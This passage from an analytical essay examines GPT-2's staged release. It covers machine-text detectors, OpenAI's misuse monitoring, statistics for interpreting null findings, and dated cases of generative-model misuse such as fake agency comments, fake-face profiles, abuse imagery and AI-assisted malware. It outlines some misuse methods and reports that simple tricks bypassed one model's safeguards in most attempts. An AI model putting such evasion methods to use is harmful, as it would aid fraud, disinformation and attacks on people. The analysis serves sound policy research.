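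The group concluded that releasing generators was critical, because defenders would otherwise have few ways to respond. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers added that keeping the weights private would not stop a serious adversary. The largest Grover cost about $35,000 to train, and a well-funded propagandist could build a larger model. He also pointed out that Grover recognised GPT-2's news articles 96% of the time without having trained on any.

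Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits but replied that it also enabled misuse, and that the defences could be breached. They also had evidence against the technical claim. Fine-tuned RoBERTa consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal capacity at detecting GPT-2's text, even though RoBERTa is a poor generator and splits text into word fragments differently. The two groups tested different models on different kinds of writing, so both results may be correct. But OpenAI's result shows that the best detector for a model need not be that model, and that defenders can manage without it if they have a large and varied supply of its output.

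It is difficult to get varied enough output to train a detector, as Middlebury's test illustrates. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie pasted text from their fine-tuned extremist models into the public web version of the Grover detector, which had never trained on such text. Grover caught only a small percentage of it, far less than it caught of ordinary GPT-2 output, but labelled nearly all the human texts correctly. The researchers argued that even this could be useful, because if a detector almost never flags human writing, flags on just 1% or 2% of a network's posts are reasonable grounds for suspicion.

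The argument is sound if the false-alarm rate is known. At a 2% detection rate, a network with 10,000 synthetic posts would get 200 flags, whereas the same number of human posts would get about 10 if the detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand. But Middlebury's sample was too small to establish a rate that low. Even a perfect score on 50 human texts would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, at which the detector would flag human posts more often than synthetic ones.

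Ordinary GPT-2 samples would not have prepared a detector for the text of those extremist models. Producing suitable samples meant fine-tuning GPT-2, which requires its weights. Zellers was right about this, but his argument is a better case for giving detection researchers access to a model, as he did with the largest Grover, than for releasing it to everyone.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The GPT-2 detectors work poorly on text from newer models. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a RoBERTa detector trained on the public GPT-2 output against text from four newer models. They measured how often a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. RoBERTa's results ranged from about 0.40 to 0.78. On news it was below 0.5 for all four models, so it tended to rate the human journalism as more machine-like.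 A BFI brief on the same research, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that the detector misclassified up to 78% of human text. Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors on either human or machine text.

General-purpose models now do as well as the specialist tools. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram 4.1 did equally well, though one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes it. On the site with a million posts, those rates would mean 9,700 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones.

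The false-alarm rate may be higher on current writing. Among 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, Carbon flagged 0.5%, or about four. Desai and colleagues could not confirm who wrote the articles. If people wrote them all and the rate held elsewhere, the site would get nearly 5,000 false alarms, and only about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

Text that people get from a plain request has not become harder to detect as models have grown, although OpenAI expected it would. The detectors have grown too, and today's models have recognisable styles. Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the developer behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. GPT-2 had a less distinct style, probably because it continued whatever kind of web page it was given. Its four sizes showed fairly well how detectable GPT-2 was, but they were a poor guide to later models.

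Machine text that imitates a particular author still evades detectors fairly often. Epoch AI showed three leading models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations, and between 24% and 29% of those in scientific writing. They missed at most 1% of the text produced by plain requests. Epoch AI used only prompts, but someone with a model's weights can also fine-tune it on the author's writing.

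Texts written partly by people and partly by machines are also hard to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on real application essays from before ChatGPT. Both produced very few false alarms, but the number rose when the researchers counted a verdict of "mixed" as AI use. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high false-alarm rates even for Pangram, particularly under definitions of AI text that don't depend on who first produced it. In the propaganda operation that Kreps and McCain had in mind, a person writes the opening and a model continues it, which would produce this sort of mixed text.

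## Watching for misuse between stages and what finding none means

With detectors this unreliable, OpenAI had little hope of finding misuse of GPT-2 by scanning the web for its text. Its staff instead looked for people discussing or planning misuse, and by November 2019 they had found some talk but no attacks. This mattered because OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan to release the full model. How reassuring the result should have been depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice an attack.

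### Where OpenAI looked

OpenAI's staff read websites and anonymous forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. People often coordinate such campaigns in public, so OpenAI treated forum talk as an early sign of what users might be building in private. It also consulted security experts and other AI researchers, talked with defence and intelligence policymakers, and considered demonstrations that particular kinds of misuse were possible.

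Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers, in rising order of skill and resources:

- people with few skills and little money, who might have an ideological motive or just be curious
- people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for flooding websites with spam
- highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state, which security researchers call advanced persistent threats

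People in the lowest tier can still do damage. Solaiman and colleagues gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it offensive phrases until it began tweeting them, and Microsoft took it down. Anyone could also give GPT-2 an offensive opening to continue, although it did not learn from its users as Tay did.

In the middle tier, programmers had already built and shared tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, a chat service. OpenAI saw a high potential for misuse because malicious groups organise on the same sites. But it expected that turning such a tool into a working campaign would take time, and judged the immediate risk minimal.

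OpenAI thought the top tier was the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. It was also the tier that OpenAI could observe least, because professional groups do not plan their operations on public forums. OpenAI's monitoring therefore worked best on the people least able to do serious harm. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting professional groups, and that governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do so.

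### What OpenAI found

Solaiman and colleagues reported these results from the public forums:

- no direct misuse of GPT-2
- discussion of misuse, which had declined by the time of the May release
- a small number of explicit public plans for misuse
- no clear sharing of malicious code, and no large-scale misuse

The people who discussed misuse showed little understanding of machine learning. When OpenAI's staff checked again, they saw no sign that these people had the skills, resources or plans to act on it, and they attributed the earlier discussion to the news coverage in February. The staff acknowledged that none of this ruled out misuse, particularly by states. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say which governments or why.

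Before the full release, OpenAI's staff saw some people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing, which require huge numbers of messages because so few recipients respond. Nobody seemed to be writing code or documentation for these uses. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the two lower tiers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, but allowed that states or sophisticated criminals might be working unseen. When OpenAI released the model, it also said that it could not be aware of all threats.

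OpenAI kept watching for misuse, and its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that talk of misuse rose and fell with media coverage of language models. Its staff had seen fewer experiments with misuse and no successful deployments since the spring of 2019. "Fewer" implies that there were some experiments, but the paper does not describe them. OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups, and they had seen no discernible change in the operations that might benefit from language models.

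The decline in forum talk could mean that people had lost interest, or that the serious ones had moved to private channels. The link with media coverage makes lost interest more likely for most people. The few explicit plans are harder to dismiss because OpenAI did not publish what they were or whether anyone carried them out.

The absence of malicious code is only limited evidence that nobody misused GPT-2, because the same program can post the model's output to Reddit whether its owner wants to post jokes or propaganda. By the autumn of 2019, anyone who wanted to misuse the model could fine-tune it and post its output with ordinary public tools, without writing or sharing anything that a forum reader would recognise as malicious.

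### When finding nothing is informative

Vets face a similar problem when a country wants to declare its cattle free from a disease. They cannot test every animal, and no test is perfect, so a lack of positive results does not prove that the disease is absent. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The usual method is to estimate how likely the tests were to find the disease if it was there.

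The same reasoning applies to a null finding, meaning that monitoring found no misuse. Let *p* be the chance, estimated before anyone looks, that misuse occurred during the window. Let *q* be the detection probability, the chance that monitoring would detect misuse if it occurred. Assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm, which is reasonable if staff investigate every suspicious case.

There are then two ways to find nothing. Misuse may have occurred and gone unnoticed, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or it may not have occurred, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pq*, so

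chance that misuse occurred, after a null finding = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

| Chance of misuse before looking (*p*) | After a null finding, *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Someone who thought the chance of misuse was 50% should lower it to 17% if monitoring that would catch four cases in five finds none. If the monitoring would catch only one in ten, they should lower it only to 47%. Someone who was 90% sure of misuse should still think it more likely than not after the better monitoring finds none.

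OpenAI did not publish an estimate of *q*, and a single figure would not have been enough because the probability of detection depends on who is misusing the model. It was presumably fairly high for a teenager boasting on a forum, much lower for a criminal gang and close to zero for an intelligence agency. If *q* is 0.02 for a state, finding no misuse lowers a 50% chance of state misuse only to 49.5%. OpenAI's null finding was therefore some evidence about individuals and gangs, but almost none about intelligence agencies.

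Detection also depends on how much misuse there is. Meletis and colleagues explain that vets first choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection their testing should be able to detect. For example, testing 59 random animals from a large population with a perfect test gives a 95% chance of finding a disease that infects 5% of them. If the disease infects only 0.1%, the chance is about 6%. Vets are also supposed to define in advance what counts as a case, the population and the study period.

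Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's monitoring found no large-scale misuse, but they did not define "large-scale", name the forums monitored, or say how many posts anyone had read. An outsider therefore cannot estimate, even roughly, how likely the monitoring was to detect misuse.

A null finding is easier to believe when there are other reasons to expect it, which in the formula means a low *p*. There were some good reasons in 2019. The analysts OpenAI consulted doubted that a large investment in language models was worthwhile for a state, because no one had convincingly shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were at a very early stage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* adds that even if a disinformation bot writes nonsense only 1% of the time, someone still has to check its output. These arguments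 probably deserved more weight than the forum search. They are less convincing for spam, since senders may not care if some messages are gibberish.

### How much misuse could have gone unnoticed

A second calculation puts an upper limit on how often misuse could have been happening. It comes from medicine, where researchers often have to interpret drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such evidence, recommends the "rule of three". If none of *n* patients has the side effect, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 3/*n*. So a trial of 300 patients with no cases is compatible with a true rate of 1%.

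To apply the rule to misuse, suppose that separate incidents occur at a steady average rate of *r* per week and that monitoring would notice a share *d* of them. Over *T* weeks, the expected number of noticed incidents is *rdT*, and the chance of noticing none is *e* to the power of −*rdT*. That chance falls to 5% when *rdT* is about 3, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is

*r* = 3 / (*dT*).

The first and last pauses in the GPT-2 release each lasted 11 weeks. For a window of that length, the limits are as follows:

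| Share of incidents noticed (*d*) | Upper limit per week | Upper limit over 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 6 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 30 |
| 1% | 27 | 300 |

Even if OpenAI's monitoring had caught every incident, finding none would not have ruled out a rate of about one every four weeks. If it caught only one incident in ten, as many as 30 could have occurred in the last window without making it surprising that OpenAI found none. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number may well have been zero.

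A longer wait lowers the limit, but it is very hard to make up for poor monitoring by waiting. With a *d* of 1%, OpenAI would have had to watch for 1,100 weeks, or about 21 years, to reach the limit that perfect monitoring gives in 11 weeks.

Drug researchers know how many patients they examined, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* still tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before being reassured that they found none. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's people say they haven't been burgled, burglary there is at least rare, but hearing the same from only 10% of them means much less. OpenAI was probably closer to the 10% case, or below it, and did not know the percentage.

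The calculation also assumes that misuse occurs at a steady rate. If people need months to learn a new tool and build something with it, finding no misuse in the first 11 weeks is weak evidence that there will be none in the next 11.

### The Medicaid comments

Between the last two release stages, a Harvard undergraduate used GPT-2 to write more than half the comments in a US government consultation. Idaho had asked for permission to add work requirements to its Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes, and the public could comment on a federal website from 3 October to 2 November 2019. US agencies have to consider relevant comments, and courts had blocked similar schemes in other states after officials failed to consider objections.

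For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss collected 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations on similar proposals in 17 states and replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's. He then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on them, using a free online notebook by the programmer Max Woolf. The model generated about 179,000 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001.

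From 26 to 30 October, a short program on an old laptop submitted the comments one at a time, with random pauses. After 897 comments, something began blocking the laptop's internet address, though Weiss could not tell whether the agency or a contractor was responsible. The program sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. The 1,001 comments made up 55% of the 1,810 that the website received. Weiss estimated that such an operation would cost under $100.

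He also asked people whether a bot or a human had written each comment, whereas the Cornell surveys had asked readers whether a story was credible. The 108 people who took the main test had first shown that they could recognise obvious examples, but they were right only 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They labelled 31% of GPT-2's comments as bot-written, and 33% of the comments that Weiss presumed were human.

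On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew every comment. He had put a short tag on each one so that officials could find them. OpenAI released the full model the next day and reported that it had seen no misuse.

This was a demonstration, not an attack. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), Weiss explained that he wanted agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies. But until 4 November, he had done nearly everything a dishonest lobbyist would have done, so the study accidentally tested OpenAI's monitoring, and there is no sign that OpenAI noticed.

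One missed case isn't enough to establish how likely monitoring is to detect misuse, since even monitoring that catches 90% of cases will miss one in ten. More worryingly, Weiss's operation left little to detect, and any similar operation would have been just as hard to notice. He used public tools and had no need to discuss his plan on a forum. The people reading the comments could not recognise them as machine-generated, and a real attacker would not have confessed as Weiss did.

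Weiss also used a model that had been public since February. Withholding the larger versions did not stop him, because the smallest, once fine-tuned on thousands of examples, was good enough to write short comments on a narrow subject. Someone still had to edit its output, as OpenAI had said, but reading two thousand short comments takes a few days at most.

People could also flood a public consultation without GPT-2. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules requiring internet providers to treat all content alike. According to an analysis that Weiss cites, more than 21 million came from programs that swapped synonyms in a template. Researchers could identify those comments afterwards from their wording. GPT-2 added little to the number of fake comments a person could produce, but it made them much harder to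 recognise.

### What later searches found

Other researchers have since looked for machine-written text in places OpenAI did not search. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on a random sample of 500 million English web pages. The share of pages with high scores jumped at the beginning of 2019, and the researchers suggested that better text generators might be one explanation.

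The detector also gives high scores to bad writing in general, so the suspicious date may not indicate misuse. This was the paper's main finding. On a sample of pages that two people had rated for quality, the detector's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, compared with 0.45 for a program trained to recognise spam. When Bahri and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring pages, they found machine translations, websites selling essays to students, strings of search keywords and nonsense hidden on pornographic pages. Older software can produce all of these. The smallest GPT-2 also did not become public until mid-February, so it cannot explain anything that went online in January.

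Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, used the same detector on scientific papers. They had noticed papers that replaced standard terms with bizarre equivalents, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Many were in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Of 389 abstracts from its early 2021 volumes, all from papers accepted within 30 days, 81% scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on the detector. Among 139,236 abstracts from the same publisher that year, 3% did.

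Something was clearly wrong at the journal, but GPT-2 may not have been involved. Cabanac and colleagues tried the detector on Chinese abstracts translated with Google Translate, and 36% scored at least 0.9. When they translated good English abstracts into Chinese and back, the share scoring that high rose from none to 20%. Translation alone does not seem to account for 81%. But GPT-2 tends to produce likely words, and "counterfeit consciousness" is a very unlikely way to refer to artificial intelligence. The phrase looks more like the work of software that swaps words for synonyms, and the researchers found free websites that rewrite text in much this way. They said their evidence fell short of "any definitive proof".

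The link to GPT-2 is firmer when the people running a bot have named the model themselves. Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2021), in *TweepFake*, collected 3,711 tweets from ten accounts that used GPT-2 to imitate real Twitter users. They found the accounts by searching for profiles and code that mentioned text generation, so they could only find bots whose owners were open about it. They knew of no case of anyone misusing such text on social media.

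The evidence on commercial text is less specific. Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*, studied three services that sell machine-written articles to people trying to improve their websites' search rankings. All three used Transformers, the family of models that includes GPT-2, but they may not have used GPT-2 itself. These cheap articles clutter the web and resemble the spam that OpenAI worried about in February 2019, although selling them is generally legal.

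None of these studies identified anyone who used GPT-2 in 2019 to defraud people, harass them or run a propaganda campaign. OpenAI's finding of no large-scale misuse has therefore held up so far. Later researchers also struggled to find users who wanted to stay hidden, but in the years since, a leak, a prosecution or a social media company's investigation could have exposed a big campaign. The lack of later discoveries is much less reassuring about small operations like Weiss's.

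### What hosted access would have shown

OpenAI had no record of what people did with the GPT-2 weights they downloaded. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 through hosted access, which let it see every request. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that within two years the company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse the model.

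Much of the misuse surprised OpenAI. It had designed its rules and detection mainly around misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software, but it then found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. This is a reason to doubt the GPT-2 search as well. Forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns were a sensible place to look for propagandists, but someone selling fake remedies would probably have talked elsewhere, if at all.

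Better visibility does not entirely explain the difference between hundreds of cases and none. GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2 and needed no technical skill to run, so more people presumably wanted to misuse it.

Someone with the records may still miss a problem in them. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, a spam program that used one of OpenAI's hosted models to write a different message for each website it targeted. AkiraBot ran for four months without OpenAI noticing, longer than any of the pauses between GPT-2 versions. The security firm SentinelOne found it and told OpenAI, which closed the spammers' account.

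Forum monitoring can work well when people are selling something, because sellers need to advertise. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found 14 of them by searching underground marketplaces and forums. The first listing appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings grew from two to twelve that July and August. Three of the services, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, ran on older models that OpenAI hosted, and they stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. If the sellers had used downloaded weights, OpenAI could still have read their advertisements, but it could not have disabled the models.

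## How long misuse takes to appear and whether the pauses were long enough

OpenAI's searches could find only misuse that had already happened and left a trace, which usually takes time. The misuse lag is the time from a capability's release to its first harmful use, and the reporting lag is the time from that use until the public learns of it. The three pauses between GPT-2 versions lasted 78, 109 and 77 days. Unless OpenAI noticed a case before the public did, misuse could affect its next decision only if the two lags together fit within the pause.

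### From a release to a report

Getting a model to run is usually quick. Anyone could download GPT-2 in minutes, and Shepperd's fine-tuning code for the second version appeared a day after the weights. Today's largest open-weight models are harder to run. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, needs at least 217 gigabytes, a requirement that Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, called brutal. Some criminals avoid the cost by using other people's machines. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over models exposed online and use them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

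Next, someone has to turn the model into a usable tool. OpenAI expected this to be slow for GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues also worried that someone might one day build a simple program that let anyone mass-produce text. They compared GPT-2 with face-swapping, which spread to unskilled users once there was an app for it. They thought such a program for text was a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

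Finding a use for a model can take longer than either step. The smallest GPT-2 had been public for 33 weeks when Idaho opened its Medicaid consultation, and Weiss began submitting fake comments just over three weeks later. There was a similar delay with GPT-J, a language model that the research collective EleutherAI released in June 2021. Nearly a year later, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned it on millions of posts from a notoriously hateful board on the forum 4chan. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board without revealing what it was. He seems to have started the project only in May 2022 and finished it by early June, so most of the delay came before he had thought of the idea.

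Misuse takes time to carry out and to discover. AkiraBot, a spam program that used one of OpenAI's hosted models, ran for four months before an outside firm exposed it. Whoever discovers a case may also need weeks to investigate before publishing.

The date of a first report gives only an upper limit on the misuse lag, because misuse may have started much earlier without anyone noticing. The date can also depend on when people began looking. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, started recording AI-generated images in May 2023 and confirmed its first cases within about five weeks, as one would expect if the images had already been circulating for some time.

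Even the upper limit is reliable only if investigators identify the model correctly. If they attribute an image to a generator released last month when it came from one released two years ago, the calculated lag will be far too short.

Undiscovered cases are a bigger problem, because they are not a random sample of misuse. A careful intelligence agency is less likely to appear in the public record than a student who confesses or a YouTuber who makes a video about his bot. The known lags therefore come mostly from people who were careless, unlucky or happy to be found.

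### Six cases with dates

The following cases have a reasonably clear release date and a dated report. StyleGAN, from the chip company Nvidia, generates photographs of people who do not exist, and Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, generates images from written descriptions.

| Capability and release date | Documented use | First known use | First report | Weeks from release to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
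| StyleGAN code, about 9 February 2019 | Fake LinkedIn profile | Early March 2019 | 13 June 2019 | 18 |
| StyleGAN code, about 9 February 2019 | Network of fake Facebook accounts | Unknown | 20 December 2019 | 45 |
| Smallest GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Fake comments to a US agency (a demonstration) | 26 October 2019 | 4 November 2019, to the agency | 38 |
| GPT-J, June 2021 | Bot on a 4chan board | May or June 2022 | June 2022 | About 52 |
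| Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | Sexual images of celebrities | 17 August 2022 | Late August 2022 | About 1 |
| Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | Images of child sexual abuse | Before July 2023 | 18 July 2023 | 47 |

Many incidents can't go into such a table because nobody has said which model the culprits used. AI Incident Database's *deepfaked celebrities* lists a Russia-linked campaign of September 2026 that put cloned celebrity voices into fake news videos about Democratic candidates for the US Senate. The voice generator isn't named, so there is no release date to count from. The same is true of the hijacking agent that Markovic describes. A developer watching for misuse of its own weights may likewise learn of a crime without learning that its model was involved.

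### Fake faces

StyleGAN is a useful comparison with GPT-2 because its code came out within a week of the smallest GPT-2 model. On 11 February 2019, a programmer launched a website that showed a new StyleGAN face each time the page loaded, so anyone could save a fake face without installing anything.

By early March, a LinkedIn user calling herself Katie Jones was making contacts in Washington and falsely claiming to work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In *Spy used AI-generated face to connect with targets*, Satter (2019) found that her 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state and a senior aide to a senator. Several experts thought a computer had generated her portrait, pointing to inconsistencies around the eyes and a smudge on one cheek. The account resembled known espionage operations on LinkedIn, but nobody established who ran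 it.

Keir Giles, a Russia specialist in London, was suspicious of Jones's invitation for reasons unrelated to her face. He had recently been caught up in a separate espionage operation, and he thought he should have heard of her if she had worked in his field for years, as she claimed. According to PCMag's *LinkedIn Profile With AI-Generated Pic Tried to Schmooze With DC Insiders* (2019), Satter wrote on Twitter that he had learned of the profile the month before his article. He published on 13 June. If the portrait came from StyleGAN, the misuse lag was about four weeks at most and the reporting lag was about 14 weeks.

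If Nvidia had released StyleGAN in stages and paused for 11 weeks after the first, the pause would have ended in late April. By then Jones had been contacting officials for well over a month, but the public didn't know, so Nvidia could in good faith have reported no misuse and continued the release.

The starting date is uncertain because Satter's experts identified the type of program, a generative adversarial network (GAN), but not StyleGAN in particular. If the picture came from an earlier Nvidia face generator, which dates from 2017, the lag from release to first known use was at least 14 months.

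Fake faces took longer to appear in large numbers. On 20 December 2019, Facebook removed a network of 610 accounts, plus pages and groups, that promoted a media outlet called The BL. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (Gleicher, 2019) linked the network to Epoch Media Group, an American media company, and to people working for it in Vietnam. About 55 million accounts followed one or more of the network's pages. Dozens of the fake accounts had AI-generated portraits. The Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab and the analysis firm Graphika called this the first large-scale use of fake faces they knew of (DFRLab, 2019).

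Facebook said it had acted on the accounts' behaviour, not the content they posted. DFRLab noted that some of the accounts were created minutes apart and that some posted through an automation tool. Such patterns can expose an operation even if its pictures or text are flawless, but the operation first has to grow large enough for them to show. Facebook announced the removal of the accounts 45 weeks after the release of StyleGAN's code and six weeks after OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

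Government use appears in the record later still. In September 2020, 19 months after StyleGAN, Facebook removed 155 accounts for acting on behalf of a foreign or government entity. The accounts, some of which used GAN portraits, had posted mainly in Southeast Asia on subjects such as Beijing's interests in the South China Sea (The Next Web, 2020). The Next Web's *Russia’s most notorious troll farm reportedly used deepfakes* describes a small operation aimed at left-leaning voters in the United States and Britain. Graphika found that all six portraits of the editors of the operation's fake outlet came from GANs.

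By the end of 2022, influence operations routinely used GAN portraits. Meta said that more than two-thirds of the operations it had removed that year used them, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022). Ben Nimmo, who led Meta's threat intelligence, thought operators used them because downloading a fake face was easier than stealing a real photograph, whose owner might complain.

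A possible first case of a model being used in an influence operation appeared within a month, but such use took nearly four years to become routine. With luck, a short pause might have caught the first case, but it could not have shown how common the practice would become.

### Sexual images

Stable Diffusion had the shortest misuse lag in the table, at minus five days from its official release. Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August 2022, according to Willison (2022) in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. The weights had already leaked onto 4chan, where users made pornographic images of celebrities. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates this misuse to 17 August.

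The exact date is doubtful because the database entry relies on one news report. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts the leak 12 days after Stability AI began offering hosted access to the model. Both dates can be right only if hosted access started by 5 August. In either case, the misuse became public within about a week of the official release.

This harm came quickly because one person with a suitable computer can make such an image in an afternoon, without customers, accomplices or a network of accounts. The image is harmful as soon as it circulates. People who share their results on a public forum also shorten the reporting lag to almost nothing.

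People have good reason to hide images that are illegal to possess. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI as IWF ‘sounds alarm’* (2023) reports that between 24 May and 30 June 2023 its staff investigated 29 reports of web addresses with suspected AI-generated child abuse images and confirmed seven. The foundation published the findings on 18 July, 47 weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. Its staff had also found advice that offenders had written for one another. Those offenders had presumably been practising for a while, which again suggests that the misuse lag was well below 47 weeks.

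The foundation's July announcement did not name a model. The Star's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images could flood the Internet* (2023), an Associated Press story about the foundation's fuller report that October, mentions "tools like Stable Diffusion", so the table's starting date is plausible but not certain. Actionable AI-related reports rose 380% in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

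The two Stable Diffusion cases involve similar technical work, but the abuse images, which people made in secret, took much longer to be reported than the celebrity images, which people made openly. The abuse images were the more serious crime, and a pause of 11 weeks, or even the nine months of the whole GPT-2 release, would have ended before they were reported.

### Abusive text, fraud and spam

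GPT-4chan is the closest parallel to the automated abuse that OpenAI feared in 2019. Its posts were often racist or sexist, and most of the board's users did not realise they were arguing with a program. Kilcher wanted to see how the model would behave in a real setting and announced the result himself, so the reporting lag was only days or weeks. The misuse lag was close to a year, even though the model and the training posts were not hard to obtain. Judged by that lag, the forum monitoring of 2019 ended rather early.

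Fraud seems to have taken longer. WormGPT, a writing service for criminals reportedly based on GPT-J, appeared in 2023, roughly two years after the model. Technical difficulty can't explain a wait that long. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and showed a huge number of people what language models could write. The first advertisement that the *Malla* researchers found for a criminal language-model service dates from April 2023. The sellers probably responded more to new demand than to new weights. If so, the lag for this kind of misuse depends on an event that no developer could have foreseen when setting the length of a pause.

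Spam could appear sooner, because spammers already have mailing tools and need only a supply of text. It also tends to leave fewer clues about its source. An email provider may block a million messages without anyone asking which model wrote them.

### Malware and hacking

LAMEHUG, a malicious program discovered in 2025, used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model released the previous autumn, so the misuse and its discovery together took less than a year. In August 2025, analysts found PromptLock, apparently the first ransomware to use a local language model. It used gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released that month. PromptLock turned out to be academic research; otherwise it would have been the fastest case. A developer in the middle of a pause might have stopped its release because of this false alarm.

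GLM-5.3 is a more worrying test because it can do part of the attacker's work itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, until 28 August, because it had turned out better at finding security flaws than planned.

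More than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw "little public evidence that much has changed". Then, in what some people called Black October, companies disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of hacks increased. On 30 October, nine weeks after the release, Lambert published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his view that society would cope, but admitted he was nervous about it.

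The October events cannot be used to measure how long misuse of GLM-5.3 takes to appear. A disclosed flaw is not an attack, defenders also use AI to find flaws, and Lambert did not connect any of the hacks to this model. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to create a web page that could copy files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to lure people to the page. Still, the release would have seemed uneventful after five weeks, and four weeks later that was no longer clear.

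### Whether the lags are getting shorter

Lags will probably get shorter. Someone who wanted to automate abuse with GPT-2 had to find or write the code, but current models can write it on request. More people also know what the models can do, so people think of harmful uses sooner. Among the text and malware cases, the combined lag fell from about a year for GPT-4chan to somewhat less for LAMEHUG.

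Two cases are too few to establish a trend, though, and they involve quite different people. The table does not show a steady decline either. A fake face from 2019 may have been in use within four weeks, before most people had heard of generative AI, while the abuse images of 2023 took 47 weeks to become public.

The combined lag also looks shorter for recent models than it really is, because slower cases can't have been found yet. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3 had been public for 14 weeks, so any misuse traced to it by then must have a combined lag of 14 weeks or less. Investigators have had seven years to find slow cases for GPT-2. A fair comparison would count only what was known about each model after the same number of weeks.

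The time between a model's release and its misuse has probably shortened where lack of skill used to be the obstacle, as with hacking, because better models help criminals write code and messages. It's much less clear that the time between misuse and reports of it has shortened, since better models don't make criminals more likely to disclose which model they used.

### How much an 11-week pause would catch

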